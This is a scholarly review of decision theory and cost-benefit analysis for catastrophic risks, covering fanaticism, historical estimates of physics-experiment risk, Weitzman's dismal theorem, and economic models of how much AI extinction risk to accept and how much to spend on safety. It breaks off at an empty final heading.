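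In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines both arguments, whose premises contradict one another once gambles can have infinitely many possible results. Fanatics can limit the premises to finite cases, but they then have to explain why principles that seemed obvious in general hold only in those cases. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some objections to moderate views affect only the less plausible ones, and that fanatics face the other objections too. Fanaticism also brings back the problem of infinite value, since someone who would give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large finite prize would do the same for a tiny chance of an infinite one.

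Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle position on which a rational person may give tiny probabilities a great deal of weight or very little, but may not go to either extreme. He also gives a case in which remote facts do seem relevant. Humanity must build one of two spacecraft to escape destruction. Each will work only if a different theory of physics is true, and the theories are equally likely. If the first is true, the universe is full of other civilisations; if the second is, we are alone. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to choose the craft that works if we are alone, because this makes it much more likely that intelligent life survives somewhere.

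On this view, a government can rationally refuse to sacrifice billions of people for a one-in-10^20 chance of a gain. This refutes the claim that the sacrifice is rationally required, but it does not show that making it would be irrational.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. A simple cut-off fails because any outcome can be divided into many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, in which people ignore the very best and very worst outcomes up to some small total probability, except to break ties.

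This version still has strange implications near the cut-off, wherever the cut-off is set. If it is 1 in 100,000, for example, a chance slightly above that of saving one person counts as better than a chance slightly below it of creating 10^80 good lives.

A more serious objection for policy is that the probability of extinction may not be tiny. If a policy lowers it from 5% to just under 5%, extinction and survival both have probabilities far above any reasonable cut-off, and only the difference the policy makes is tiny. The rule ignores neither outcome, so the 10^52 future lives count in full.

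A government could decide to ignore tiny differences as well. Suppose it always prefers sparing 1,000 people a painful illness to lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million. If it makes this choice a million times, starting with no risk, it spares a billion people the illness and makes extinction certain. Each step seemed better than the last, but the result is clearly worse than the starting point. Tarsney proves a general version of this result and concludes that ignoring all tiny differences leads to circular preferences.

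### Stochastic dominance

In his 2019 paper, Tarsney proposes rejecting stochastically dominated options, a rule that makes no direct use of expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a dominated option. But the rule seems too weak to be useful. It doesn't rank saving one life for certain against a 20% chance of saving ten, because the first option has a better chance of saving at least one life and the second has a better chance of saving ten.

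The comparison changes if people care about the total value in the world and are very unsure what that total is. Suppose the uncertainty is so great that one extra life raises the chance of reaching any given total by about one in a trillion. Ten extra lives raise it by about ten in a trillion, so a 20% chance of ten lives raises it by about two in a trillion. The gamble now has a better chance of reaching any given total than the certain option does, so it dominates, and it also has the higher expected value. The result requires that extremely high and low totals not be too improbable.

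The same reasoning limits how much an enormous prize can matter. A one-in-10^20 chance of 10^52 lives can raise the chance of reaching any given total by at most one in 10^20, however large the prize. For ordinary totals, saving one person for certain raises that chance by far more, so the gamble doesn't dominate the certain rescue and a person may refuse it. Tarsney recovers much of ordinary expected value reasoning without its most extreme requirements.

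One objection is that the verdict depends on uncertainty about things unrelated to the decision, such as how well the lives of past animals went. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but causes a war that kills 2 billion people, and that survival would lead to a vast future. If one life changes the chance of reaching a given total by one in a trillion, the war lowers that chance by about 0.2 percentage points and the reduced extinction risk raises it by up to one point. Dominance then requires the government to adopt the policy. If one life instead changes the chance by one in ten billion, the war lowers it by about 20 points and the government may refuse. Tarsney concedes that this kind of dependence seems implausible at first, but he defends it.

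### How much is this century's survival worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning and the moral importance of future lives for the sake of argument, but disputes how much is at stake. In *High risk, low reward*, he analyses a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, and counts only if humanity survives it.

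Let W be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, and then gains v and faces the same future again. So W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives

W = v(1 − r)/r.

Suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risk unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v + W, which equals v/r. The policy is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, so removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

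If r is 20%, the future is worth only 0.8/0.2 = 4 centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth 5 centuries, so the gain is half a century. The gain is small because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway.

The higher the risk per century, the less each percentage-point cut is worth. Suppose that v, the value of a century of human life, is 10 billion lives. With a 5% risk per century, a one-point cut is worth 0.2v, or 2 billion lives. With a 20% risk, it is worth 0.05v, or 500 million. The break-even risk of a war that would kill 2 billion people without endangering humanity's survival is then 100% in the first case and 25% in the second. Both are well above the 4% that follows from counting only people now alive, but far below the result of multiplying by 10^52.

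Thorstad tests several more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from the present, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that distance, it is worth 4.5 times as much. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth five-ninths as much. All these figures are much higher if the risk per century is low, so the case for astronomical stakes is weaker for people who think the risk is high.

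### The time of perils

The usual reply is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that the risk is high now but will fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries.

This could greatly increase the stakes. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. If only this century is dangerous, removing a fraction f of its risk is worth 2,000fv instead of fv. If the danger lasts five centuries, the value falls to about 820fv, and if it lasts twenty, to about 30fv. The reply therefore works best if the danger ends soon and the later risk is extremely low.

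Thorstad answers that the hypothesis is a questionable empirical claim without good support. People who believe that the risk is now high need a reason to expect it to fall steeply and stay low, and he does not think they have given one.

In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) responds to a related paper by Thorstad, arguing that even a small chance of lasting safety is enough to make preventing extinction extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever make the risk nearly zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Preventing extinction now is then worth a hundredth of what it would otherwise be, which barely matters if the starting figure is 10^52. In a comment on the post, mhendric objected that the case now needs extra assumptions, including a technology that can remove nearly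 all other dangers, and that many people would therefore find it less attractive.

Bentham's Bulldog shows in reply that doubts about the time of perils cannot refute the case for astronomical stakes unless they establish that lasting safety is almost impossible. But the case then depends on multiplying a modest chance of an immense future by whatever small change in risk a policy achieves. Someone who rejects fanaticism may refuse to give that product its full weight.

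### A test for policy

A government cannot wait for philosophers to settle these disputes, but it can ask whether a policy still looks worthwhile when the calculation counts only people alive now and ignores changes in probability too small for any evidence to support. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% passes this test if its risk of starting a war that kills 2 billion people is below 4%. A policy that cuts the risk by 10^-20 avoids less than a billionth of one expected death, so almost any harm or expense would outweigh the benefit.

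The test has to treat a policy's harms the same way. If one war in ten would kill everyone, that possibility stays in the calculation because its probability is not tiny and the victims include everyone now alive. A far-fetched scenario in which a treaty leads to extinction centuries later is excluded, just as a far-fetched benefit is.

Some policies will fall between the two examples. A policy with the same benefit and a 20% risk of war fails the test but would pass on Thorstad's model, even if the risk of extinction is 20% per century. It may still be the right choice, since future people may matter as much as present ones. But its defenders have to argue openly that possible future lives can justify a large risk to people alive today.

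## Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

A government can compare two dangers by their expected deaths, but most precautions cost money. To decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, a regulator needs a monetary value for the lives it would save. Economists have a standard way to value small risks of death, but it works badly for disasters that could kill everyone.

### The value of a statistical life

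Suppose that a pollutant gives each of 100,000 people a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, and that each would pay $100 to remove the risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so a filter that removes the pollutant is worth buying at $6 million but not at $15 million. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use figures of roughly this size. Estimates of this value usually fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, according to Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*. The economist Charles Jones has used the same quantity to calculate how much risk from AI would be worth accepting.

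Cost-benefit analysis prices small changes in the risk of death, and these prices cannot simply be scaled up to large risks. Someone who pays $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to remove a 10% risk, which is more than most people own. The payment people would demand to accept a risk rises even faster, since many would not accept certain death for any sum.

The value of a statistical life is also harder to apply to a catastrophe that could kill everyone. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, or roughly 700 years of the world's current output. A whole society cannot afford to pay that much, and each further sacrifice hurts more as people grow poorer. The measure also reflects only what people will pay for their own safety, so it leaves out the people who would have been born later and the comfort many people take in knowing their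 families and communities will outlive them.

### The atmospheric ignition threshold

In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere by starting a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread around the planet. Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a colleague found it unreasonable to expect such a reaction. They conceded a "distant probability" that it might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. They recommended further work but did not estimate the risk.

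In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, a physicist who had helped lead the Manhattan Project. She reported that he had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than about three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) argues that no meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Kent infers that Compton probably did state it, because he apparently never corrected the interview, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large, because no plausible conditions could start the reaction.

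Bethe's reply concerns the size of the risk and leaves open whether three in a million would have been acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 20,000 people a day on average. If the bomb shortened the war by even a day, the risk might seem worth taking, provided one ignores future generations, the people the bomb killed and the dangers of the nuclear age that followed.

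### Expected deaths from a particle collider

A similar question arose around 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a negatively charged strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could absorb ordinary nuclei and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea, but two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years, and one group used the Moon's survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk. The other used the observed rate of exploding stars, and concluded that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

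The second group called this limit safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

The first group's most cautious assumptions gave a limit of about 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier draft, they had described a weaker limit, of about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them.

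Both figures are upper limits, and the true risk may be zero. But Kent argues that anyone who offers a limit as sufficient proof of safety must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is exactly that high. He thinks no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. He considers a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone at least as bad, because people are generally averse to risk and because losing many lives together is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

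Alvaro de Rújula, who led a panel on the subject at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But regulators don't ignore tiny probabilities, even when far fewer people are at risk. Kent cites British rules for nuclear waste sites, which required the annual risk of certain accidents to be below one in a million, though such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people. A one-in-a-million annual chance of killing five people amounts to 0.000005 expected deaths a year. An accident that kills 6 billion people would produce the same number of expected deaths at a probability of about 10^-15 a year. Kent concludes that an acceptable limit must be well below that.

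Kent then adds future generations. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^17 future lives. This is ten million times the number now alive, so the acceptable limit falls to well below 10^-22 a year. Compton's three in a million would then mean an expected loss of 300 billion lives. Kent describes the estimate as crude and accepts that many people will reject it.

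An obvious objection is that the calculation ignores the benefits of research. Kent replies that the judgment about 120 deaths already allows for them, since people would refuse those deaths even knowing that the collider advances science. He grants that the stricter limit of 10^-15 may be too severe, because an experiment might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But the collider's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible, and benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking.

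He also rejects the argument that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which he puts at no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent's limits suit the collider because the physicists could have waited without endangering anyone. A government that is considering a treaty or an attack on a weapons programme may face a risk of catastrophe whatever it does. If the risk of every option exceeds 10^-15 a year, a fixed limit at that level rules them all out, so the government has to compare the risks. Kent's procedural advice still applies. He wants societies to agree on acceptable limits before a particular project comes up, with the help of experts who have no stake in it.

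### The dismal theorem

Kent's method requires a definite limit on the probability of a catastrophe and a definite number of deaths. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers the case where neither is available. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite.

The first step is that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have lost most of theirs. In a common economic model, its value is 1/C², where C is a person's consumption as a share of today's level. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable, and if it falls to a hundredth, 10,000 times.

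Under a bell curve, extreme outcomes become unlikely so quickly that they hardly affect the average, provided the spread of the curve is known. In practice, people estimate the spread from limited data and must allow for it being larger than estimated. Weitzman shows that this uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of losses falls much more slowly as they become more extreme than it would under a bell curve.

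Suppose that a disaster of size k divides consumption by 10^k, and that its probability is proportional to 10^(1−k²) if the tail is thin and to 1/k^10 if it is fat. Under both assumptions, a 99% loss of consumption is about a thousandth as likely as a 90% loss, so experience of disasters up to that size would hardly reveal which assumption is right. The table shows the value of an extra unit of consumption multiplied by these relative probabilities.

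| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × probability, thin tail | Value × probability, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 0.01 | 17 |
| 0.001% | 10^10 | 10^-14 | 1,000 |
| One ten-billionth | 10^20 | 10^-79 | 10^10 |

With the thin tail, the contributions soon become negligible and the total is about 110, but with the fat tail they eventually grow without limit, so the total is infinite. People who want to maximise expected utility would then give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

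Losses have a limit, since they can't be worse than everyone dying. Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption and treats every worse outcome as equal to the floor. This makes the total finite, but its size depends on where the floor is. In the example, the fat-tailed total is about 130 if the floor is 0.1% of today's consumption, 1,500 if it is 0.001%, and 17 billion if it is one ten-billionth of today's consumption.

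He derives the floor from a number, λ, that resembles the value of a statistical life divided by yearly consumption. For an individual, λ is about 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. For the survival of civilisation, or of all life on Earth, λ is presumably much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

In this model, surviving with consumption C has a utility of 1 + λ − 1/C, and death has a utility of 0. Someone who consumes 1 and faces a probability p of death therefore has an expected utility of (1 − p)λ. Giving up a fraction w of consumption to remove the risk gives a utility of 1 + λ − 1/(1 − w). These are equal when

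w = pλ/(1 + pλ).

For tiny risks this is almost exactly pλ, the usual cost-benefit answer. For larger risks it always stays below 100%, so nobody is willing to pay more than they have. But the result depends heavily on λ. Weitzman calculates that if λ is 1,000, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000.

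The economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only if the tail is fat and people are so averse to extreme losses that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. But someone with such preferences would sacrifice nearly everything to remove even the tiniest chance of an asteroid strike that would end all consumption. Since societies do not behave this way, Nordhaus saw no general reason to abandon ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

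This is a good objection to the infinite result, which depends on unbounded utility just as the St Petersburg gamble does. It is weaker against the version with a floor. Weitzman points out that removing the infinity may leave a very large number whose size depends on an arbitrary choice of floor. More data makes the tail thinner, but for any finite amount of data, a low enough floor still produces an enormous answer. To set the floor, an analyst has to decide how bad the end of civilisation would be, and can't determine that from markets or surveys.

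Weitzman proposes more research into how likely the worst outcomes are and how to make them less likely, rather than spending everything on prevention. He accepts that the theorem matters more for some dangers than for others. It matters less for large asteroid impacts, whose probability is fairly well established because astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits. His list of other possible catastrophes includes nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. He also notes that remedies may have fat tails of their own. If an attack on a weapons programme could start a war with no clear limit on the damage, attacking and holding back may both have infinite expected losses. Comparing those losses would then favour neither option, as can happen in Pascal's wager.

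### Several catastrophes at once

Governments also have to choose which catastrophes to prevent, because they cannot afford to prevent them all. Martin and Pindyck show that comparing the costs and benefits of each precaution separately can lead a government to buy too many precautions.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society pays to avert them. Welfare is −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ and C₁ are consumption today and at the future date, and consumption starts at 1. If society averts neither catastrophe, future consumption is 1/4 and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5. Averting one at no cost would raise welfare to −(1 + 2) = −3, so society would give up as much as 40% of consumption at both dates to avert it, because −3/0.6 = −5. It would give up as much as 60% to avert both, because −2/0.4 = −5. This is less than the 80% found by adding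 the amounts for averting each one alone.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption at both dates. Each looks worthwhile by itself, because 35% is less than 40%.

| Policy | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to avert one catastrophe and accept the other. Once society has averted the first, the future is less bleak, and averting the second is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than its cost.

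Many small precautions can have the same effect as a few large ones. In a fuller model, Martin and Pindyck suppose that society faces many threats, and that averting each one costs 1.5% of consumption and brings a benefit worth 2%. Society should avert only about 17 of them, or about 6 if it is more averse to losses, because each payment makes the next one more painful. Tackling the worst threat first and then considering the others can also be a mistake. In one of their examples with three threats, the best policy is to avert the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

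Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to rough estimates for seven threats (a major pandemic, a climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes). Averting all seven would cost about 16% of consumption and bring benefits worth 34%, but the best policy is to avert five and accept the climate catastrophe and the earthquakes. With greater aversion to losses, the best policy is to avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck describe their figures as speculative, so the example is better evidence that the value of one precaution depends on the others than that any one of them isn't worth its cost.

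The model is less suited to human extinction. It treats most catastrophes as events that can happen repeatedly, and it requires that the distribution of losses not have too fat a tail, which excludes the case that worried Weitzman. But the basic argument applies to any expensive precaution. If a limit on AI development would cost a tenth of world income, a government cannot judge it properly without considering how much it also plans to spend on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

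### Preparing for the worst under stated conditions

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that a government should prepare for the worst case without a full calculation only in certain circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, under conditions that he takes largely from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic possibilities.

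The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a similar rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Governments should guard against the worst case, but choose cost-effective measures and consider any dangers those measures create. A precaution may be unjustified if it is extremely expensive or uses up money needed for more serious problems. These limits help both rules avoid Manson's objection that a strong precautionary principle would also forbid the precaution.

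Both rules would support a cheap measure such as inspecting data centres, if uncontrolled AI is a realistic threat and inspections create no comparable danger. They are less useful for deciding on a preventive attack, because attacking and holding back may both have an unacceptable worst case. If so, neither option guarantees a tolerable minimum, so Gardiner's conditions fail and the government has to estimate probabilities. People may also disagree about whether the conditions hold. The physicists who dismissed strangelets on theoretical grounds would presumably have denied that the danger was realistic, but some of the public thought it was.

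In 2025, Druzin and colleagues made a legal case for regulating AI that requires less evidence of danger. They acknowledge that most experts who warn about extinction from AI do not call it likely, and that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. But they base the duty to regulate partly on the human right to life, which in their view requires governments to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that existing laws such as the European Union's AI Act do not meet this duty because they address narrower harms and do not directly address the risk of extinction.

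This argument supports regulation more clearly than it supports dangerous enforcement. The right to life also protects the people whom an airstrike or a war would kill, so a state that cites that right to justify force has to explain why the threat to some lives outweighs the threat to others.

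## Economic models of how much AI risk to accept

Advanced AI complicates cost-benefit analysis because it creates danger but may also make people much richer and help them live much longer. Economists and philosophers have built models that weigh these benefits against the risk of extinction, or that calculate how much to spend on reducing it. Most of their calculations use finite values for human survival, but the acceptable risk of extinction still ranges from zero to 97%, depending on the case.

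### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. He first set out his model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the simplest version, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If society survives and switches the AI off, consumption stays at the level it has reached forever. To simplify the algebra, Jones assumes all the growth and risk arrive at once.

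The stopping condition depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones measures in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here c is yearly consumption, u(c) is the utility of living for a year at that level, and u′(c) is the utility of a small extra unit of consumption. Death has a utility of 0. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

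Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth 6 years of consumption, a cost of 0.01 × 6 = 6%. The extra year is worthwhile. As people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further consumption, so v rises. Society should stop when the cost equals the benefit, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the AI should run until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, the first year costs 0.02 × 6 = 12% and brings only 10%, so society should never switch the AI on.

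This condition does not depend on the size of the population or the weight given to the future. Extinction would deprive every later generation of life, but in this version every later generation also enjoys the extra growth, so counting them raises the loss from extinction and the gain from growth by the same proportion.

### Why a ceiling on utility matters

How long v takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table gives results for three utility functions that Jones considers, with today's consumption set at 1, growth at 10% and the annual risk at 1%.

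| Utility of a year of life | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + log c (no ceiling) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c (ceiling of 7) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) (ceiling of 6.5) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v rises by 4 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, and society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to reach that level. If utility instead has a ceiling of 7, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to its starting level. In that case v rises by 4, from 6 to 10, when consumption has grown by just 57%.

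A ceiling on utility also limits the extinction risk worth taking for unlimited wealth. Some economists think AI could cause a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite within a finite time. If utility has a ceiling of 7 and life today has a utility of 6, infinite consumption makes life only one-sixth better. People whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept a probability of extinction p only if (1 − p) × 7 is at least 6, so p can be at most 1/7, or about 14%. With a ceiling of 6.5, the limit is about 8%.

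Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a summary and extension of Jones's work, notes that if the potential benefit has no ceiling, a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction. This is Pascal's wager with infinite wealth as the prize, and it supports risking extinction rather than preventing it whatever the sacrifice.

The acceptable risk is also lower for richer people. With a ceiling of 7, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept an annual risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. The limit is 1.7% at the average and 0.8% at twice the average. Jones therefore expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble on AI than people in rich ones. A single worldwide policy would take more risk than some people want and less than others would accept in return for growth.

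The weakest premise is the annual risk. Jones describes his two values, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up", yet with logarithmic utility the optimal period of use is 40 years at 1% and zero at 2%. The risk is also fixed in the model, although safety research might lower it.

Another doubtful premise is that only AI produces growth. Houlden instead assumes that the economy grows 2% a year without AI. If utility is very close to logarithmic, this shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 and cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. He also examines a case where AI brings 30% growth and a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption loses value slowly and either society gives enough weight to the future or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. In his other cases, delaying growth reduces welfare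 more than the added safety raises it.

### When AI also lengthens life

Bounded utility makes large AI risks harder to justify, but Jones finds one important exception. If AI leads to medical advances that lower death rates, large risks of extinction can be acceptable even when utility is bounded. Extra consumption matters less and less as people grow richer, but extra years of life are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

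Suppose, for simplicity, that people face a constant 1% chance of dying each year and discount their future by another 1% a year. Their remaining life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of present life. If AI halves the death rate, their remaining life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, so they should accept a one-off risk of immediate death of up to 1 − 50/67, or about 25%. With a utility ceiling of 7, infinite wealth alone justified a risk of only 14%. Combined with the lower death rate, it would justify about 36%.

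Population growth has a similar effect. Houlden describes a version in which AI makes the population grow at a rate b, and the stopping condition becomes v(c) = g/(δ − b). If the annual risk is 2% and AI adds 1% a year to the population, society should run the AI for as long as it would with a 1% risk and no population growth. This result assumes that creating new people makes up for killing existing ones, which many people would reject. The calculation about death rates doesn't need that assumption, because it concerns the same people throughout.

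### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and works out how much society should spend to make it safer. At $10 million per statistical life, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects decades of life. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, society could spread the cost over that period, spending roughly 5% of GDP a year.

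Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In response, Americans limited their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts put the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more, so Jones suggests that comparable spending to reduce that risk could be worthwhile. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

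The $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much risk the money can remove. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, or a quarter of a percentage point. On these assumptions, he calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the recommended spending falls to 5.9% of GDP.

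He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. With no weight on future generations, the best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The zeros came from cases where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he also counted one future generation, equal in size to the present one, the share of simulations with a best budget of at least 1% of GDP rose to 84%.

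A direct comparison of costs and benefits suggests that these budgets are too large. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs a person almost 1.6 years of income. After discounting, Jones values the life at stake at about 120 years of consumption, so lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth 0.0033 × 120 = 0.4 years of income. The model seems to measure the value of life in years but spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the value of safety tenfold. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the main example buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, or if each dollar removes about two and a half times as much risk.

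The willingness to pay $100,000 does not depend on this part of the model, and it shows that living people have a strong interest in reducing even a 1% risk. But the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP on safety is usually justified is much less certain, because it relies on the doubtful comparison of costs and benefits and on guesses about what that spending achieves.

### Catastrophe prevention without future generations

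In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for a specific package of measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and adopt Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. These imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, by these estimates an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

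Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, more money for nuclear inspectors and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 5/9 of 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.055 points.
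2. Across 330 million people, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their $517 billion share of the benefit is enough to cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If that cut is combined with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

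The weakest premise is the assumed effect of the package. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit the available evidence about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They think this is a modest claim, but it is still a judgment. At the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate, the package would need to prevent a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600 to break even.

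This judgment also explains why Shulman and Thornley's conclusion is more favourable than that of a corrected version of Jones's example. The package costs about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. On Jones's main assumptions, spending that much would lower a person's risk of death by only about 0.005 percentage points, a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley expect. Both calculations value lives in much the same way, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the spending would reduce risk.

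The pandemic measures have firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost less than this and achieve more. But these measures account for over 90% of the itemised costs, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion, so the calculation is of little use for judging very large AI budgets.

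Shulman and Thornley also defend cost-benefit analysis on democratic grounds. A government that gave overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations might pay scientists to abandon slightly risky research, build permanently isolated refuges and cut pensions and medical care to fund them. Most voters would reject such a government. Cost-benefit analysis is based on what citizens will pay for their own safety, so it rarely requires sacrifices far beyond their interests. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would also reduce the risk of human extinction by almost as much as the more demanding approach. If voters come to care more about the distant future, the government could pay for refuges too.

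One objection is that a budget based on standard values of life may still be unpopular. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person comes from the same values, and voters might well refuse a tax of 5% of GDP even if it would benefit them on average. The democratic argument is stronger for the $400 billion package, which costs each American about $120 a year and does not involve force.

### Launching superintelligence for the benefit of living people

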